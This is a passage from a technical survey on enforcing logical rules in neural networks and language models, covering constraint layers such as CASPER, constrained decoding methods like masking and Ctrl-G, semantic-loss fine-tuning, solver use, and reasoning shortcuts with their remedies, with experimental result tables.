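If the layer starts with A, it accepts A, because 0.51 is above 0.5, and then has to reject B. The result is about 95 times less probable than "B without A", which the layer would have returned if it had started with B. An interval layer that processed A first would make the same mistake, because it would limit B to 0.49. Rules of this kind are common, and ROAD-R contains 214 of them.

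Konathala and colleagues prove that CASPER's output satisfies the rule for any variable order. They also prove that the output is always the one obtained by choosing the highest-scoring allowed value at each step, so the behaviour in this example follows from their theorem. They analyse how the order affects the computing resources needed for preparation, but report no comparison of accuracy under different orders. Starting with the most certain variable in each image would help in the example, but each order needs its own preparation.

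### Routes across Warcraft maps

Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on Warcraft maps of two sizes, using the same type of image network for every method. A route is valid if it connects the two corners, and optimal if no other valid route has a lower total weight. Any method that needed more than five seconds per training example timed out. DeepSoftLog, one of the methods in the table, is a probabilistic logic system that uses the rule only during training.

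| Method | 12×12, valid | 12×12, optimal | 30×30, valid | 30×30, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSoftLog | 68.3% | 65.1% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| CTSketch | 62.8% | 60.4% | 6.1% | 5.1% |
| CCN+ | 100% | 74.2% | timed out | timed out |
| SPL | timed out | timed out | timed out | timed out |
| CASPER | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |
| CASPER, only in training | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
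| CASPER, only after training | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |

On the large maps, CASPER was the only method that always returned a valid route, but just 12.1% of its routes were optimal. About 40% had a total cost within 10% of the best route's. The main obstacle seems to be the network's scores. In a further experiment with a different output format, about 7% of the routes were optimal, and an exact search using the same scores, limited to routes that only go right or down, did no better (6.3%).

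EXAL and the diffusion model found more than 80% of the routes on maps of this size, but their networks only predict how hard each square is to cross. A shortest-path algorithm then computes the route, which is always valid. Konathala and colleagues excluded such methods because they wanted the network to predict the route itself. Someone who just needs a good route is probably better off with a method that uses the shortest-path algorithm.

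SPL timed out on the small maps in the 2026 test, although Ahmed and colleagues had run it on maps of the same size in 2022, because the two tests used different formulas. In 2022, each variable stood for a connection between neighbouring squares, and the formula allowed only routes with a length below 29, a limit the researchers took from their training data. In 2026, the variables gave the position after each move, for up to 143 moves. This formula also allows routes that visit a square twice, and a separate step removes the loops afterwards. SPL needed a variable for every possible move at every point in time, which made it too slow for the five-second limit. The time-out is weak evidence of how SPL would perform with its original formula.

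With the shorter formula, SPL could not return a route longer than the limit, even if it was the best one. The longest optimal route in Konathala and colleagues' data for the small maps has 32 moves.

### Correcting a network or training it

The last two rows of the table show that CASPER's benefit comes mostly from using the layer at prediction time. Adding it to an already trained network gave 78.3% optimal routes on the small maps, almost as many as using it during both training and prediction. When the researchers trained with the layer and then removed it, the network found 57.8%, slightly fewer than the network that had never had the layer.

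The photograph helps explain why training with the layer achieves so little. Once the layer has accepted "cat", it outputs about 0.5 for "animal" whether the network gave 0.4 or 0.1. A small change in the network's value therefore does not change the loss, and the network gets no training signal for "animal". Konathala and colleagues add a term that pulls the network's values towards the corrected ones. With this term, 78.7% of routes on the small maps were optimal, compared with 77.5% without it.

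### Sums and Sudoku boards

In another test, the network was given a set of handwritten digits and had to predict both the digits and their total. The rule required the predicted digits to add up to the predicted total. Unlike in DeepProbLog's addition task, the training data had labels for every digit. With 16 digits, the network alone predicted 98.8% of the digits correctly but only 4.3% of the totals. Adding CASPER after training raised the accuracy on totals to 84.0%.

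A network that reads each digit with 99% accuracy gets all 16 right about 85% of the time, so the layer was in effect adding up the recognised digits. CTSketch, Scallop and DeepProbLog do this explicitly by computing the total with a program, so their totals cannot contradict the digits either. CASPER's result also depends on the order in which it handles the outputs. If it had started with the total, it would have kept the network's mostly wrong totals and changed the digits to match.

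CASPER was the only constraint layer in the test that could handle more than two digits in the time allowed. With 1,024 digits, each pass through the training data took 240 seconds, almost the same as with CTSketch. Both got just over 2% of the totals right.

For Sudoku, the researchers used boards with handwritten digits from SATNet, an earlier project on learning rules from data. Preparing the rules for a whole board would have taken too long, so they applied CASPER to each row, column and box separately. This made 66.0% of the boards completely right, compared with 25.2% for CTSketch with the same type of solver network. A second network then blanked out doubtful cells and an exact solver refilled them, which narrowed the gap to 84.7% against 81.0%. CASPER's guarantee covers each row, column or box separately but not the whole board, because each cell belongs to all three and correcting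 one can create a duplicate in another.

### What the guarantee covers

If a formula has at least one valid assignment, a constraint layer returns a valid assignment for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. For example, it may label a photograph of a cushion "cat and animal", which is valid but wrong.

C-HMCNN's guarantee requires users to apply the same cut-off to all labels. Both outputs for the photograph are 0.7, so if a user chose a cut-off of 0.5 for "cat" and 0.8 for "animal", the photograph would again be labelled "cat" but not "animal".

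The guarantee also covers only the formula as written. The rules of ROAD-R concern the labels of one box in one frame. A traffic light labeled red, green and red again in three consecutive frames satisfies all of them. So does a street scene in which the detector has missed a pedestrian, because without a box there are no labels to check. The layer also enforces a wrong formula as reliably as a correct one.

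Finally, a constraint layer does not affect what the outputs detect, so the rule cat → animal still holds if the "cat" output responds to cushions. Konathala and colleagues warn that such mistakes may go unnoticed because every output looks valid. Their results on the large maps show this danger. Without the layer, only 6.4% of the routes were valid, but about four in five of those were optimal, so a valid route was a good sign that the network had read the map correctly. With CASPER, every route was valid, but only about one in eight was optimal.

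## Logical constraints on language model output

A constraint layer receives the probabilities of all labels at once, but a language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability based on the text so far, and the system picks one and appends it. A rule about the finished text can therefore depend on words the model has not written yet.

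Suppose a sentence has to end with "in the park". Almost any opening word allows this, but some make a natural ending much more likely than others. To calculate how likely, we would have to add up the probabilities of all continuations that end this way. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ continuations of 20 tokens. The circuits that shorten such sums for independent labels don't solve this, because each token's probability depends on all the earlier ones. Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* that the exact calculation is intractable for even the simplest rules about which words must appear.

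### Masking tokens that break a grammar

The most common method checks only whether a valid ending still exists, without using these probabilities. It requires a formal grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are well formed. Programming languages have such grammars, and so does JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data.

*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes a procedure for keeping a language model's output well-formed. Before each token, a parser reads the unfinished text and lists the tokens that could come next in some well-formed text. After an opening brace in JSON, for example, the parser allows a quotation mark but not a letter. The system sets the probability of every other token to zero (masking), divides the remaining probabilities by their total, and picks a token as usual. The method requires access to the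 model's next-token probabilities but no retraining.

The model's tokens rarely match the symbols of the grammar, which slows constrained generation. A model may write the operator "bvand" in several pieces, for example, and after "bv" the parser has to work out which operators are still possible. Researchers have largely solved this speed problem. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation for Java, Go, Python and JSON.

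Masking guarantees that the text so far can still become valid, but not that the model will finish it before reaching a length limit.

### Why masking changes the model's preferences

Suppose a language model is asked whether the blurry photograph shows a cat and then whether it shows an animal, and it answers each question with one token. It answers "yes" to the first question with probability 0.7 and "yes" to the second with probability 0.4, regardless of its first answer. The rule cat → animal forbids answering "yes" and then "no".

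| Output | Model alone | Conditioned on the rule | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 0.28 | 0.483 | 0.70 |
| yes, no | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| no, yes | 0.12 | 0.207 | 0.12 |
| no, no | 0.18 | 0.310 | 0.18 |

Conditioning on the rule divides the probability of each valid output by the valid outputs' total, 0.58, as a semantic probabilistic layer does. Masking cannot do this, because it leaves the probabilities of the first answer at 0.7 and 0.3 when both answers can still lead to a valid output. If the first answer is "yes", masking then forces a second "yes", so the forbidden output's entire probability of 0.42 goes to "yes, yes".

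The correct next-token probability has an extra factor:

p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, α) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) × p(α | x₁…xₜ).

The last term is the probability that the finished text will satisfy the rule α if the model writes xₜ next. It is 0.4 after a first "yes" and 1 after a first "no". The products are therefore 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for "yes" and 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 for "no", and dividing each by their total gives 0.483 and 0.517. Masking replaces the last term with 1 whenever it is above zero.

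The distortion can be much larger in longer texts. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grammar that allows 00000 and any five-digit binary string that starts with 1. If the model assigns equal probability to all five-digit binary strings, each of the 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, 00000 has a probability of 1/2, because it is the only valid string that starts with 0.

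This matters most to people who need varied samples, such as software testers, who feed a program many different valid inputs to find bugs. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for test scripts for the database program SQLite. Discarding invalid scripts would give exactly the right distribution, but only 2 of 500 were valid. An earlier correction method, ASAp, learns from failed attempts which beginnings can't lead to a valid script. After 100 samples, its output was still further from the right distribution than the output from masking.

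Their own method starts with a script produced by masking, cuts it off at a random point and has the model rewrite the rest, again with masking. It then chooses between the old and new versions using a rule that compensates for the distortion. In the two-token example, if every rewrite starts from the beginning, a change from "yes, yes" to "no, no" is always accepted. The reverse change is accepted with probability (0.28 × 0.18) / (0.18 × 0.70) = 0.4, because masking proposes "yes, yes" too often. The total of 0.58 cancels out of this ratio, so the method doesn't need to compute it. With enough repetitions, the samples follow the correct distribution. Test inputs produced this way reached more of the tested programs' code than those from masking or ASAp.

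### Estimating whether the text will satisfy the rule

GeLaTo (Zhang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) estimates the missing factor with a simpler model of the same text. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) introduces GeLaTo's successor, Ctrl-G, which has two components.

One is a hidden Markov model, which generates text from a chain of hidden states. The current state alone determines the probabilities of the current word and the next state. The researchers train it on text sampled from the language model, so that it roughly imitates the model. The other is a finite automaton, which reads a text token by token and moves between a fixed set of states. To check that "gets cold" appears, it needs three states: nothing found yet, "gets" just read, and phrase found. A text is valid if the automaton ends in the third state.

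Together they make the sum over continuations manageable. Suppose the word "cold" must appear, and the hidden Markov model has two states, "weather" and "other". Each word is "cold" with probability 0.25 in the weather state and never in the other. The weather state follows itself with probability 0.8 and follows the other state with probability 0.1. With one word left to write, the chance of "cold" is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 from the weather state and 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 from the other. With two words left, the chance from the weather state is

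0.8 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2) + 0.2 × 0.025 = 0.325,

and from the other state it is 0.0625. Each step backwards reuses the results of the step before, so the computer never lists the continuations. The time needed is proportional to n × m × h², where n is the number of tokens, m the number of transitions in the automaton and h the number of hidden states.

As the language model generates text, Ctrl-G multiplies the model's probability for each possible next token by this estimate. The estimate is zero if no continuation can satisfy the rule, so the finished text always satisfies it. An inaccurate hidden Markov model can make the text worse, but it can't make the text break the rule. For the sentence ending in "in the park", a system that only masked tokens produced disconnected words followed by the phrase, whereas Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in the park".

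GeLaTo handled only rules about keywords, and its running time could double with each added keyword. Ctrl-G accepts any rule that an automaton can express. In its main experiment, now of historical interest, models had to continue a story or fill a gap in one. Some of the 800 tasks also required certain phrases, a certain length, or both. Ctrl-G guided TULU2, a model with 7 billion parameters, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 received the rules only in their prompts. People who did not know the rules rated the text from 1 to 5. "Both" in the table is the share of texts that obeyed the rules and scored above 3.

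| Model | Continuing: quality | Rules obeyed | Both | Filling a gap: quality | Rules obeyed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2 alone | 3.83 | 23% | 21% | 2.71 | 12% | 6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4.38 | 43% | 43% | 2.27 | 29% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 4.40 | 57% | 56% | 3.44 | 36% | 24% |
| TULU2 with Ctrl-G | 4.08 | 100% | 92% | 3.67 | 100% | 79% |

GPT-4 still wrote better continuations. Ctrl-G's advantage came from enforcing the rules. These included the implicit rule that inserted text must fit what follows, which Ctrl-G treated as part of the constraint. In this comparison, enforcement worked better than instructions for the models of that time, but that is weak evidence about current models.

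Ctrl-G cannot directly use general grammars, such as that of the database language SQL, because a finite automaton cannot keep track of arbitrarily deep nesting of brackets. SHIM, a method from Özgü and colleagues, can use such grammars. It trains a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to predict from the parser's state and the next token whether the output will be valid. A simple version came closer to the correct distribution than masking did on 12 of 14 grammars for formulas about binary numbers. It took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking and 16.62 for ASAp. Results on four SQL tasks were mixed.

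*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) still uses the automaton, and optionally the hidden Markov model, but to guide many partial texts in parallel, dropping unpromising ones and copying the rest. The method guarantees a valid text within any given number of tokens and needs far fewer parallel texts than the same procedure with masking. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) applies Ctrl-G during training to make a model try out chosen patterns of reasoning. Neither method helps with properties such as politeness or safety, which have no simple logical definition. For these, *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025) uses a hidden Markov model to estimate the chance that a text will have the desired property.

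### Fine-tuning for logical consistency

A language model can also contradict itself across separate answers. For example, it may say that a daffodil is a flower and that all flowers are mortal, but deny that a daffodil is mortal. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, used the semantic loss to penalize such contradictions. They ask the model yes-or-no questions and take the probability of "yes" as the probability of each statement. They can then compute a loss from the rule flower → mortal, as with cat → animal. Because the model could also satisfy the rule by denying that a daffodil is a flower, they add the known fact that it is one.

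They trained a model with 770 million parameters on facts about seven kinds of things and tested it on 85 other kinds. The facts and 2,224 implications came from the dataset *BeliefBank*. In the table, consistency is the share of implications the model obeyed, counting only those whose condition it affirmed. "Conditions only" means that the training facts included the implications' conditions but not their conclusions.

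| Training | Facts used | F1 score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| None, with an external solver | none | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary | conditions only | 0.03 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | conditions only | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary | 10% of all | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Semantic loss | 10% of all | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary | 75% of all | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Semantic loss | 75% of all | 0.95 | 0.98 |

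The large gain in the middle of the table is partly due to a weak baseline. About 90% of the facts were false, and the ordinarily trained model learned to answer "false" to nearly everything. The experiment also did not test the simpler alternative of deriving labels by logic and adding them to the training data. Once "flower" is known to be true, the only valid assignment is "flower and mortal", and the semantic loss becomes −log p(flower) − log p(mortal). This is the ordinary loss on two labels, so training on the derived label "mortal" would have the same effect. The semantic loss differs from the ordinary loss only when the facts and rules allow several assignments.

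Consistency is still a soft constraint in this method, which covers only short answers. For longer outputs, *A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (2023) approximates the probability that the rule holds for texts close to one the model has just generated. This made GPT-2 less toxic and improved accuracy and consistency on structured tasks.

### Do format rules make answers worse?

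Several studies found that language models reason less well when they have to answer in JSON or a similar format. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the effect of asking for the format in the prompt from the effect of enforcing it by masking. On mathematics, science and logic puzzles, the request alone lowered the accuracy of six open-weight models by 3.9 percentage points on average. Masking raised the share of correctly formatted answers from 55.7% to 92.2% but lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points.

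Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer recovered most of the loss. Three of the four closed models showed little or no loss from the request, but masking could still do harm. GPT-5.4 nano's math accuracy fell by 59 points under an XML grammar because the model filled the answer field with placeholders instead of solving the problem.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found that Claude Haiku 4.5, which Lee and colleagues had found unaffected, solved 88.7% of hard mathematics problems in free text but only 52.5% in JSON. Fan's format was more demanding, with separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step, and many answers hit the length limit. That limit doesn't explain the whole loss, since the older GPT-4o mini lost 28 percentage points even with enough room. When the software forced GPT-4o mini to put its answer straight into a function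 call, a structured request to another program, it solved only 10% of the problems, compared with 60% in free text. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing on the same problems, and Haiku recovered most of its loss when it could reason before formatting its answer.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proved that masking the final answer cannot lower expected accuracy if the reasoning before it stays the same and the rule allows the correct answer. Masking divides the probability of a valid answer by numbers no greater than 1, so that probability can only rise or stay the same. In the two-token example, masking makes the proportions wrong, but "yes, yes" rises from 0.28 to 0.70 and "no, no" stays at 0.18.

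This is compatible with the loss Lee and colleagues measured, because their grammars also constrained the reasoning. Lee and colleagues also tried to recover answers from badly formatted text, whereas Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if a program could not extract it, so correct formatting counted for more in their scores.

Rules about the content of the answer helped more than rules about its format. In one task, models had to join the last letters of four names, so the answer had to have exactly four letters. Enforcing both the format and this length raised the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model from 86.8% to 89.9% without changing its reasoning. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped, but it lowered one model's score on competition problems by 6.6%. For code, *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that smaller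 models gain more than larger ones when the constraint fits the intended program.

### Calling a solver or a proof checker

A language model can also pass the logical reasoning to another program. In a scheduling problem, for example, it can write the requirements as formulas and call a solver, which searches for a valid assignment. Marra and colleagues note that such solvers can handle problems with millions of variables. This approach may therefore make it easy to enforce rules that no practical grammar or automaton could express.

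The solver's guarantee applies only to the formulas it received. If it returns a schedule, the schedule satisfies them, and if it correctly reports that none exists, further searching won't find one. The model can still misreport the result unless the system passes on the solver's output directly.

A solver can also correct answers that the model has already given. *BeliefBank* (2021) stores a model's answers and uses a solver to change any, such as "a swallow is a fish", that clash with the others. This improved consistency and accuracy without any training, but the solver must be available whenever the system answers questions.

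A proof checker, such as the one in the proof language Lean, verifies every step of a proof that the model proposes. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, however unreliable the model is. The checker can't guarantee that the model will find a proof. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a neural network with this kind of checking. Masking can ensure that a proof follows Lean's grammar, but a grammatical proof can still be wrong.

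Grammar constraints complement solvers by preventing malformed formulas, which a solver cannot parse. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that masking therefore makes models more accurate at translating text into logic. However, neither tool checks whether the translation is right. If the model writes animal → cat instead of cat → animal, the solver will validly conclude from that rule, and the fact that a dog is an animal, that a dog is a cat.

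## Correct answers from wrongly learned concepts

A correct formula can lead to a wrong conclusion if its symbols don't stand for what their names suggest. This can happen whenever a network learns its concepts only from the final answers, as in the burglary alarm and digit addition examples, because different readings of an input may lead to the same answer.

Take again the car that has to stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and may go otherwise:

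stop ↔ (red light ∨ pedestrian).

Each training picture has a "stop" or "go" label, but no labels for the lights or pedestrians. A network can merge the two concepts into "red light", as described earlier, or swap them, so that each output responds to what the other should detect. Either way, every decision is correct, and more pictures with the same kind of label would not expose the mistake.

The mistake becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts under other rules. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. If the network has swapped the concepts "red light" and "pedestrian", the ambulance stops at a red light on an empty road and drives on when a pedestrian is crossing. If the network has merged both concepts into "red light",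 the ambulance stops for neither red lights nor pedestrians.

Supervision is even weaker in the digit example from Marra and colleagues, where the only requirement is that three unlabelled images satisfy a + b = c. A network can meet this requirement by classifying every image as 0. This is the only wrong solution if the same network classifies all three images and the training data contain every possible sum. Let h(d) be the digit the network outputs for an image of d. Because 0 + 0 = 0, h(0) must be 0. Because 1 + 1 = 2, h(2) must be 2 × h(1), and continuing this way gives h(9) = 9 × h(1). No digit is above 9, so h(1) is either 1, which is the correct solution, or 0. One labelled image of a 1 would rule out the wrong solution, provided the network gives the same output for all images of a 1.

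### Counting the wrong solutions

Let g be the true combination of concepts in an image, and β(g) the answer that the rules give for it. A mapping α assigns to each true combination the one that the network predicts. In their overview of the subject, Marconato and colleagues call α a reasoning shortcut if it gets at least one combination wrong but preserves every training label, so that β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. The number of shortcuts is

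Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1.

The sum counts all mappings that preserve the labels, and subtracting 1 removes the correct one. The formula assumes that the image determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the answer.

Under the driving rule, there are four possible true combinations of red light and pedestrian. If neither is present, the car may go, and the network gets that answer only by predicting "neither". The other three combinations (red light only, pedestrian only, both) all mean "stop", so for each of them the network can predict any of the three and still give the right answer. That makes 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings from true to predicted combinations, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

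If M combinations lead to the same answer, that answer contributes a factor of M^M to the number of mappings that give correct answers. For XOR, which tests whether two bits differ, two combinations lead to each answer, so there are 2² × 2² = 16 such mappings, of which 15 are shortcuts. For the sum of two digits, a network that reads both images together could learn any of about 5 × 10⁷⁸ such mappings.

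DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks all have the same shortcuts of this kind, because they agree with ordinary logic when the concepts are certain. The choice of method can still affect which solution a network learns. Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, encoded rules and constraints in a single matrix and found that how a system connects its rules to the network is critical to avoiding shortcuts.

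### When the labels settle the meaning

No shortcuts exist if every combination of concepts leads to a different answer and the training data contain every combination. Few tasks meet this condition, because they usually have far more combinations than answers.

Restricting the network makes the condition easier to meet. Suppose the "red light" output can depend only on the traffic light, and the "pedestrian" output only on whether there is a pedestrian. A picture with neither must then produce neither concept. A red light alone must produce "red light", because nothing else in that picture could make the car stop, and a pedestrian alone must produce "pedestrian" for the same reason. This rules out all 26 shortcuts, but only if the training data includes a picture of a pedestrian without a red light. If every pedestrian in the data appears with a red light, a network that never detects pedestrians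 still makes every training decision correctly.

Digit addition works in a similar way if the same network reads each image separately. Two images of the same digit d sum to 2d, so h(d) + h(d) = 2d and h(d) must be d. Marconato and colleagues' overview includes a more general theorem by Wang and colleagues from 2023. If one network reads k objects separately, and the rule gives different answers for (0, 0, …), (1, 1, …) and so on, then a low label error guarantees a low concept error. The guarantee weakens as k grows, because the bound on the concept error shrinks only with the k-th root of the label error. For two digits, cutting the label error to a hundredth cuts the bound to a tenth.

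XOR fails this test because (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the same answer, so the network described earlier could swap the two digits. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to such symmetries in the rules. Another example is a task whose label is only the last digit of a sum. Shifting every digit by 5, so that 2 and 4 become 7 and 9, changes the sum from 6 to 16 but leaves the label at 6.

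One can look for shortcuts before training a model. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduced rsbench, a collection of tasks with known shortcuts, along with a tool that writes the conditions on α as a propositional formula and counts its valid assignments. The tool assumes that each predicted concept depends on a single true one. For the rule that three bits are all 1, it finds six mappings, one for each order of the bits. For XOR of three bits it finds 24, because flipping any two bits also leaves the answer unchanged. With a single training example, the number for XOR rises to 192.

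For DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, a count of zero shortcuts also rules out solutions in which the network spreads its probability over several wrong combinations, because with these methods such solutions can only be mixtures of shortcuts.

### Label accuracy beside concept accuracy

Bortolotti and colleagues trained five kinds of model on three rsbench tasks. In the first, a network added two digits after training only on pairs of two even or two odd digits. It can mistake even digits for odd ones, and the reverse, and still get the right sum, for example by reading 4 + 8 as 5 + 7. In the second, it judged whether pictures of coloured shapes followed the same pattern. In the third, it chose the permitted driving actions in computer-generated street scenes. The last column of the table gives the results for an emergency vehicle that may pass red lights. All numbers are F1 scores out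 of 100.

| Method | Digits: labels | Digits: concepts | Shapes: labels | Shapes: concepts | Driving: labels | Driving: concepts | Emergency: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 | 6 | 87 | 25 | 80 | 49 | 62 |
| Logic tensor network | 66 | 5 | 77 | 35 | 82 | 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck model | 89 | 44 | 36 | 59 | 60 | 61 | 45 |
| Plain network | 57 | 7 | 72 | 33 | 93 | 44 | 47 |
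| Network with CLIP | 62 | 4 | 99 | 32 | 90 | 43 | 81 |

DeepProbLog got most of the sums right while misreading nearly all the digits, and its predictions used only about half of the ten digits. The concept bottleneck model, which predicts concepts and then computes the answer with a simple learned layer, learned the best concepts because it was the only model given any concept labels. On the shapes and the driving scenes, its last layer was too simple to compute the answers well.

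The plain network and the one built on CLIP, a pretrained vision-language model, predict the answer directly, so the researchers had to search for concepts in the networks' internal activations. This method is noisy, and the resulting concept scores may be misleading. The CLIP version had the lowest concept score in the driving task, but its performance dropped the least under the emergency rules.

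Van Krieken and colleagues later found the same gap. On the task with even and odd pairs, a network trained with the semantic loss got 97.38% of the sums right but 0.33% of the digits. The network mentioned earlier, which got nearly every sum right but misread most of the digits, was trained on selected pairs of the digits 0 to 4. It got 0.48% of the sums right on test pairs outside that selection.

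### Labelling the concepts

Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper tested several remedies on the even and odd digits, using 16 of the 100 possible pairs for training. One was to label some of the concepts. Another was reconstruction, in which a second network redraws the image from the predicted concepts and extra variables for handwriting style. A third was an entropy term that rewards using all ten digits about equally often across the data. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for labels and concepts.

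| Added to training | DeepProbLog: labels | Concepts | Semantic loss: labels | Concepts | Logic tensor network: labels | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.1 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.2 | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 | 0.1 | 99.5 | 0.1 | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 | 0.1 | 99.4 | 0.1 | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Concept labels | 84.9 | 0.1 | 99.3 | 21.5 | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Concept labels and entropy | 91.9 | 88.0 | 99.4 | 41.5 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
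| All three | 95.4 | 96.2 | 99.5 | 47.2 | 98.1 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough, but combining concept labels with the entropy term worked well for two of the three methods. The third, the semantic loss, benefited less, probably because its network predicts the sum with a separate layer and so depends less on the concepts.

On BDD-OIA, a dataset of real dashcam pictures with 21 concepts and four driving actions, concept labels raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 39.4 to 60.5, while its action F1 fell from 71.4 to 68.2. The labels didn't help with left turns, because annotators had marked many of the relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

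Labelling is expensive, and in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misidentify the concepts in the others. Systems that process objects separately need fewer labels, since what they learn about one object applies to others. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes a network that divides a scene into objects and learns properties such as shape and colour with as little as 1% of the concept labels.

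### More tasks and more rules

A second task with the same concepts can rule out mappings that fit the first. If the car also trains on emergencies, in which it must stop for pedestrians but not for red lights, only 4 of the 27 mappings remain. At most, they confuse a pedestrian alone with a pedestrian at a red light, which makes no difference under either rule.

Multi-task training greatly improved concept learning in Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments, which used only three pairs of digits. DeepProbLog's concept F1 was 0.0 when it learned only the sums, 37.6 when it learned only the products, and 99.8 when it learned both. With both tasks, the semantic loss also reached 99.8, and the logic tensor network reached 98.3.

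Adding a second task requires a second set of labels, and the task has to be one that rules out misreadings. Suppose the only training examples are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network could read 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 4 and 1. Asking it which digit in each pair is larger doesn't expose this mistake. Marconato and colleagues' overview recommends asking for the product instead and states that only the correct reading then remains. But a network could still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, which leaves both the sums and the products unchanged. Asking for the sum, the product and which digit is larger would leave only the correct reading.

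Extra rules about the concepts, such as that a traffic light can't be red and green at once, can have a similar effect without extra labels. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights but recognises green lights correctly breaks this rule whenever someone crosses in front of a green light. An expert has to know which rule is missing, though, and digit addition has no sensible rule to add. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* proposes a softer version, in which background knowledge makes some combinations of concepts more probable than others before training.

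### Reconstruction and separate objects

Reconstruction prevents a network from merging concepts. If the network reads every digit as 0, the second network lacks the information to draw the right digit (unless the variables for handwriting style also reveal it). Reconstruction doesn't prevent the first network from swapping concepts, because the second can learn to draw a 4 whenever the first outputs 5. This may be why reconstruction alone didn't help on the even and odd digits. Reconstruction also requires an additional network, and redrawing a real street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit.

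Processing each object separately takes fewer resources and can be very effective at preventing shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on XOR of three bits and on digit addition, this time with every combination in the training data. Of the runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly, 83% to 100% had learned a shortcut, depending on the task and method. None had when the networks processed each bit or digit separately.

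This success depended on complete training data. The networks in the table of remedies also processed each digit separately, and without further help their concepts were almost entirely wrong. Processing objects separately also requires finding them first. This is easy for two digits side by side, but a street scene needs an object detector, which makes its own mistakes.

### Ensembles that reveal doubt

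If nothing can determine what a concept means, the network should at least be uncertain about it. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several networks one after another. Each has to predict the labels correctly, but its concepts should differ from those of the earlier networks. One network might read both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", and another might read both as "pedestrian". Averaging their predictions gives each of these two concepts a probability of 0.5, while the networks still agree about green lights.

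On the selected pairs of the digits 0 to 4, DeepProbLog's confidence in its concepts was off by 69 percentage points on average, and BEARS reduced this to 37. On BDD-OIA, the error fell from 84 to 58 points over all concepts, and from 75 to 14 for those used to decide between driving on and stopping. BEARS hardly improved the concepts themselves. When van Krieken and colleagues repeated the digit test, DeepProbLog read 42.76% of the digits correctly without BEARS and 43.26% with it.

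Training an ensemble takes five to ten times as long as training one network, because it contains five to ten networks, but its uncertainty shows which concepts are worth labelling. In a task with coloured shapes, labelling the objects about which the ensemble was least certain raised concept accuracy above 90% after 50 labels. Choosing objects at random, or by the confidence of a single network, raised it to about 75%.

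The diffusion model described earlier needs just one network. It identified only 20% of the even and odd digits correctly, but its confidence was off by as little as 2.6 points, compared with 81 for DeepProbLog.

### Pretrained models as a source of concepts

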